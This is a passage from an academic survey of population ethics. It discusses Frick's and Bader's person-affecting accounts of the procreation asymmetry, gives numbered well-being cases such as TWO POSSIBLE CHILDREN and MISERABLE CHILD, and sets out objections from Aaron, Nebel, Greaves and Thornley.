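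Frick can reply that he never meant the logic to establish his conclusion alone. He says in the dissertation that his notion of a standard is itself asymmetrical and that appealing to it directly would beg the question, so he first argues from moral status that a missing happy person is no cause for concern. That argument would also rule out Aaron's extra reason, because someone who creates nobody fails to act on that reason without failing any person. This fairly answers the charge that he overlooked the problem. But his case then depends entirely on the fifth step above, where the critics can ask why only failures count.

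In the blog post *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Chappell attacks the contrast between promoting well-being and caring about people, and accuses Frick of confusing reasons directed at individuals with reasons conditional on their existence. One could reject the idea of people as containers and want to benefit each person for her own sake, while still thinking that bringing her into existence is one way to do it. Frick's dissertation does recognise such a view, on which we should create happy people because this benefits them in particular, but he again relies on the argument from moral status to reject it. His complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers gives no additional support against someone like Chappell.

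A related difficulty concerns acting for someone's sake. Aaron reports Jeff McMahan's suggestion that if we can avoid creating a miserable person for her sake, because her life would be bad for her, we can also create a happy person for her sake, because her life would be good for her. If we can act for someone's sake only when she already exists, we can do neither.

### How much the analogies support

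Aaron also doubts that promises tell us anything about procreation. Suppose you are going to bring a friend cookies anyway. Promising her beforehand usually adds nothing good, but breaking the promise disappoints her. Someone who thinks we should promote the good and prevent the bad can therefore explain why we should avoid promises we would break but need not make promises we would keep. A happy life is different because it is good for the person who lives it. Frick's best response is to claim only that the analogy shows that reasons can have this structure, and so that the asymmetry is not bizarre, even if it does not show that reasons to benefit people have it.

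Frick supports the Selection Requirement mainly by analogy. He argues that if I can make either a promise to one person that I would keep fully or a promise to another that I would keep only adequately, I should make the first. In the 2020 paper he adds the case of an employer who can hire either of two people at the same wage, one of whom would keep less of it because of high taxes. Both would take home adequate pay, but Frick thinks the employer should hire the person who would keep more, even if the two hirings would do equal good overall.

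Aaron makes the case more precise. One freelance designer would take home $4,000 and another $5,000. Both would buy the same computer, which costs the first designer $2,000 and the second $3,000 because of an import tax. Prices are otherwise similar, and hiring either does the same amount of good. Aaron reports that people think it does not matter whom you hire, which counts against the principle if the second designer's pay is more adequate.

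Frick could answer that how adequate pay is depends on what it buys, so the two designers are equally well paid and the case is no counterexample. But then the example no longer supports him either, because where one worker really would gain more from the wage, an ordinary concern to do more good explains why we should hire her. The verdict on Ann and Beth is still plausible in itself, but Frick has not shown that it follows from something we accept about claims in general.

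Two later proposals base the reason against having Ann on something bad about her life. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that we have reason to prevent the bad but not to promote the good. He counts it as bad when a life falls short of what human lives can be, even if that particular person could not have had a better one. This favours Beth, but if every happy life falls somewhat short, it may also give us a reason against having any child. Pummer appeals to the suffering that even good lives contain. This gives us a reason to create the person who would suffer less, but no reason to choose Beth if she and Ann would differ only in how much happiness they would have.

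### The survival of humanity

If happy lives give us no reason to create them, we may seem to have no reason to prevent human extinction beyond its effects on people alive now. James Lenman accepts this conclusion. Humanity will end at some point, and he sees no impersonal reason to prefer a later end to an earlier one. He argues that if having more white rhinos at one time would not be better, it is unclear why having more generations of them would be.

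Frick replies that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of capacities such as moral thought, art and a sense of history. Valuing something this way normally includes wanting it to last. People who want an Aboriginal culture to survive need not want it to have as many members as possible, and jazz lovers need not regret that the sixteenth century had no jazz. Each generation therefore has a moral reason to help humanity survive, but no reason to make it larger. This reason is overridden if future lives would not be worth living.

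Frick also addresses the worry that a few of the people we create will be miserable. Any couple who have a child impose a small risk of this on the child. Frick judges such risks in advance, discounting the possible harm by its improbability, and thinks that a ban on procreation would burden parents more. This argument works best for an individual couple, whose risk is small. Justifying a future of 10 trillion people in which 20 billion are sure to be miserable would depend heavily on the final value of humanity, and Frick does not say how much misery that value could outweigh. The value is also not person-affecting. Frick insists that humanity is not a super-person with interests of its own and would lose nothing by ending, so the reason to preserve it does not depend on its being good for anyone.

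## Comparing only populations of the same size: Bader

Unlike Frick, Ralf Bader recognises no value except what is good for people. His *Person-affecting utilitarianism* starts from an ambiguity in the total view. When we add up well-being, the value we are adding could be personal good, which is what is good for the people living those lives, or impersonal good, which is what makes the world better whether or not it is better for anyone.

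Bader shares Frick's objection that utilitarians treat people as containers, but directs it only at those who add up impersonal good. These utilitarians can agree that happiness is also good for the person who has it, but Bader thinks this is not enough. He compares them to someone who knows that a painting is beautiful, and that beautiful paintings sell for more, but values it only for its price. In his view, what is good for people must matter in itself, not just because it goes along with something else that matters.

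Average utilitarianism implies that the world can get better without getting better for anyone. If everyone has a welfare of -10, adding a person at -5 raises the average and so improves the world. We could not add her for her own sake, since her life is miserable, or for the sake of the others, who gain nothing. Bader makes a similar complaint about the total view, on which existing people may have to become miserable so that enough new people can exist. But he concedes that if existing benefits the new people, their gains outweigh the losses and the total view does not sacrifice personal good. His complaint therefore depends on rejecting comparativism.

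### Adding up and swapping places

Even a theory that uses only personal good needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Dennis McKerlie argued that we can do this only from an impersonal point of view, since neither person's own point of view includes both people's good. Bader answers that we can take a plural point of view, from which what is good overall is just what is good for these people, considered together. We already add up the good and bad periods of a single life without supposing that the total is good for anything except the person living it. This makes adding across people intelligible, but it does not show that a plain sum is the right way to combine their good.

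The theory must also be impartial, which for Bader means that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same well-being levels and differ only in who has them. He extends this to people who exist in only one of the outcomes, which settles TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN. Beth at +5 would be as good as Ann at +5, and Beth at +10 is better for Beth than Beth at +5. So Beth at +10 is better than Ann at +5, and Bader needs neither Meacham's pairing of different people nor Frick's Selection Requirement to show this.

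Having Beth is still not better for anyone, so Bader has to give up the person-affecting restriction as Arrhenius states it. He does so openly, because he thinks the restriction wrongly excludes impartiality. A case in Arrhenius (2015), *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, supports him. In one possible future, everyone has an excellent life. In the other, a different group of the same size all have hellish lives. If nobody can be better or worse off for existing, the restriction implies that the first future is not better. But Bader's own view lets us replace Ann with anyone else at +5 and lose nothing, even though he complains that impersonal utilitarians treat people as replaceable.

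### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

A person-affecting total view also needs comparativism to compare populations of different sizes. Bader rejects comparativism for two reasons. First, "better for her" compares two lives she could have, and if she never exists, one of those lives is missing. Second, how good a life is depends on what happens in it, and nothing happens in a life that nobody lives, so no facts could determine where it ranks. Roberts puts the well-being of people who never exist at 0, but Bader holds that they have no level of well-being.

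Broome has a related argument that living cannot be better for Ann than never having lived. If it were better, then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, deny that the first step follows. Greaves explains their reply by separating two assumptions. One is that a claim about what is better for Ann can be true only if Ann exists. The other is that if such a claim is true, it would be true whichever of the two outcomes came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept the first assumption and reject the second. If Ann exists, her life can be better for her than never existing, but it does not follow that never existing would have been worse for her if she had never existed.

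They explain what "better" means here with the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. Greaves mentions a similar thought, that the guardian angel of a sister you never had would surely have wanted her to be born if her life was going to be wonderful.

This seems a good answer to Broome, and it also weakens both of Bader's arguments. If "better for" relates a person to two states of affairs, as Arrhenius holds, then the relation has all its terms when the person exists, and the facts about her life can settle whether it is fitting to prefer that life. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, add that the usual metaphysical argument against comparativism proves too much, because it would imply that no world is better than any other for any person.

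Bader replies that a total view needs more than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz provide. If the mother in HAPPY CHILD has no child, then on their account nobody exists for whom having the child would have been better. Arrhenius suggests that it is enough if the outcome would be better for someone who would exist in one of the two outcomes. A comparativist can reasonably accept this, but then an outcome can be better even though it is not actually better for anyone.

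One could also say that a happy life is good for the child without being better for her than never existing. Bader thinks this would give the mother no reason to have her, because an option's goodness is a reason to choose it only if it makes the option better than the alternative.

### The same-number rule

Without comparativism, Bader can rank only populations of equal size:

A is at least as good as B if and only if A and B contain the same number of people and the total well-being in A is at least as high as in B.

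An agent may choose an option if no available option is better. In TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN, the outcome with Beth is better (20 to 15), so the mother must have Beth. In HAPPY CHILD, one outcome contains one person and the other contains two, so they are non-comparable and she may choose either. In ONE OR TWO, the outcomes contain two and three people, so their totals of 20 and 22 do not matter and she may again choose either.

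In THREE OPTIONS, the mother may have Beth or no child, but she may not have Ann, because she could have Beth instead. If she could not have Beth, she would be permitted to have Ann. What she may do therefore depends on her options, but the betterness ranking does not. The outcome with Beth is better than the outcome with Ann whatever else is available, and the childless outcome is non-comparable with both. So Bader, unlike the other three, can keep the independence of irrelevant alternatives for betterness.

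When choices come one at a time, permissions of this kind can lead to a worse outcome even if no single choice is wrong. Suppose the mother can first have Beth or decline, and if she declines, she can have Ann or no child. She may decline Beth, and she may then have Ann, although this outcome is worse than having Beth. If she knows about the second choice in advance, Bader can say that she should treat the two as a single choice among three plans. If she doesn't know, it is hard to see what we could blame her for.

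### Ruling out miserable lives

The rule does not support the verdict on MISERABLE CHILD. The childless outcome has one person and the other has two, so they can't be compared, and having the child is not worse. Bader accepts this in *The asymmetry* and adds a constraint on choice.

He first explains what makes a life miserable without comparing it with never existing. A life is miserable if making it shorter would make it better. Suppose the child would suffer steadily for 40 years and end up at -5. A life of 20 years would be at -2.5, one of 10 years at -1.25, and so on. Each of these outcomes contains the mother and the child, so the same-number rule applies, and it ranks shorter lives above longer ones. As the lives get shorter, they approach no life at all.

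Suppose someone could end the child's life at any moment and would always do so if that made things better. If the child were alive at some moment, this person would already have ended her life at an earlier one, so the child could never live. Bader concludes that we should not bring something about if we would have reason to stop all of its effects from the beginning. He calls this the shortening consistency constraint. It gives the mother a reason not to have the child, even though having her is not worse.

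Happy lives create no such conflict. Extending a happy life may make it better, but someone who kept extending it would still leave a life in existence. Having a happy child therefore satisfies the constraint, and Bader holds that satisfying it gives no reason to act. He can thus treat happy and miserable lives alike when ranking outcomes but differently when deciding what to do.

The constraint that we should not start what we ought to prevent entirely is plausible. But each reason to shorten the child's life is a reason to prefer a shorter miserable life to a longer one, and none is a reason to prefer no life. Bader therefore needs the constraint itself to get from these reasons to the conclusion that we should not have the child. The argument also requires that there be no shortest possible life. If there were one, our reasons to shorten the life would run out there, and the constraint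 would not rule out having the child. Bader argues that misery, at least, takes time and has no minimum duration. Even so, it would be strange if the case against creating a miserable child depended on how finely we can divide time.

Some lives begin well but are bad overall, as when a child has a few good years before a long and painful illness. Shortening such a life improves it only up to a point. Bader offers two responses. We can compare each shortened life only with the full one, which rules out creating the child, or we can say there is no reason against creating her, only a reason not to prolong her life past its best point. The first response fits the asymmetry as most people understand it.

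The constraint works well for large groups. If one twin would be very miserable and the other moderately happy, shortening both lives together makes things better, so we should not create them. If the happy twin's life is good enough to outweigh the other's misery, shortening both makes things worse and we may create them. Bader can therefore permit a future of 10 trillion people in which 20 billion live at -10, if the others are happy enough. Unlike Roberts, he does not have to rely on nobody knowing who the miserable people will be. But the happiness of future people still gives us no reason to bring that future about.

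### How far non-comparability spreads

Suppose two people could live at +10 each, or the same two could live at -5 each alongside a third person at +1. On Bader's rule, the first outcome is not better, because the populations differ in size. He replies that the constraint applies to everything an action brings about, including its effects on other people. If we halve all the effects of adding the third person, the original two live at +2.5 each and the third at +0.5, so the total rises from -9 to +5.5. Each further halving raises the total again, and the outcomes approach the original pair at +10 each. We should therefore not add the third person, although adding them does not make the world worse.

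This reply works only if the third person's happiness is small. If the third person would live at +40, the total with all three is 30, and halving the effects lowers it to 25. The constraint then permits us to reduce the first two from +10 to -5. Forty extra people at +1 each would have the same result. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, raises a larger version of this objection against Bader's then unpublished theory. Ten billion people could have excellent lives, or they and 90 billion others could spend fifty years in agony while enough further people had lives barely worth living. Bader's theory permits the second option. The total view requires it, which is worse, but Bader objected that the total view sacrifices people for happiness that benefits nobody, and his own theory permits the same sacrifice.

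The opposite case seems at least as serious. Suppose two people will live at -5 unless we do something that raises them both to +10 and also leads to the birth of a happy third person. Bader says that the happiness a larger population would bring to its original members is never a reason to enlarge it. He thinks this happiness gives reasons from the point of view of those who gain, but not from the moral point of view, which takes everyone into account. It follows that we may leave the two people in misery, even though helping them would be bad for nobody. It is hard to believe that a strong moral reason to help them disappears because a happy child would also be born.

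Most large policies change how many people will live, so the same-number rule by itself can rank few of them. This is a very general form of Broome's objection to greedy neutrality. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that the greediness is acceptable. According to Nebel, Rabinowicz accepts that adding people has a value that can count against other values. Bader cannot easily say this, because in his view outcomes with different numbers of people are non-comparable for lack of anything to compare, not because competing values favour each side.

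Nebel and Greaves describe a fuller version of Bader's theory that gives more guidance. It sets aside the options with the smallest population, which remain permissible unless another option of that size is better. Among the rest, it compares a smaller population with every group of the same size within a larger one. If the mother in ONE OR TWO could also have no child, having one child at +10 would be better than having two at +6, because no two people in the larger family have as high a total as the mother and the single child. But the method gives no guidance when there are only two population sizes to choose between, so it does not help in the case of the two people at -5.

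It also makes the right number of children depend on how well off strangers are. Nebel imagines a choice between having no children, two or three, where each child would live at +10. If everyone else in history lived at +10 except the ancient Egyptians, who lived at +9, having three children is better than having two. If the Egyptians lived at +11, having two is better than having three. Bader could count only the people whom the choice affects, but Nebel argues that average utilitarianism with the same restriction would do just as well and be simpler.

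Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, raises a different objection. Anna can live at +80 and die, or live at +70 until surgeons divide her brain between two copies of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each live at +100. Both would have Anna's memories and character, and her consciousness would continue in each. If only Lefty survived, the operation would seem good for Anna, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make it worse for her.

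Thornley argues that most person-affecting theories face a dilemma. If they treat Lefty and Righty as extra people, they may imply that we should not operate, although operating seems better for Anna and good for everyone else. If they do not, they have to count the happiness of every new branch, and could then require us to split happy people into vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. Bader's theory falls under the first case, because Lefty and Righty cannot both be Anna. The operation therefore increases the population, which makes the two outcomes non-comparable. His rule neither forbids the operation nor ranks it as better.

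Bader could reply that, when two populations differ in size, he never accepted that an outcome must be better overall if it is better for Anna and bad for nobody. That makes his position consistent, but rejecting this principle implies that we may leave two people at -5 when helping them would also lead to a happy birth. That case does not depend on any view about what happens when a person divides.
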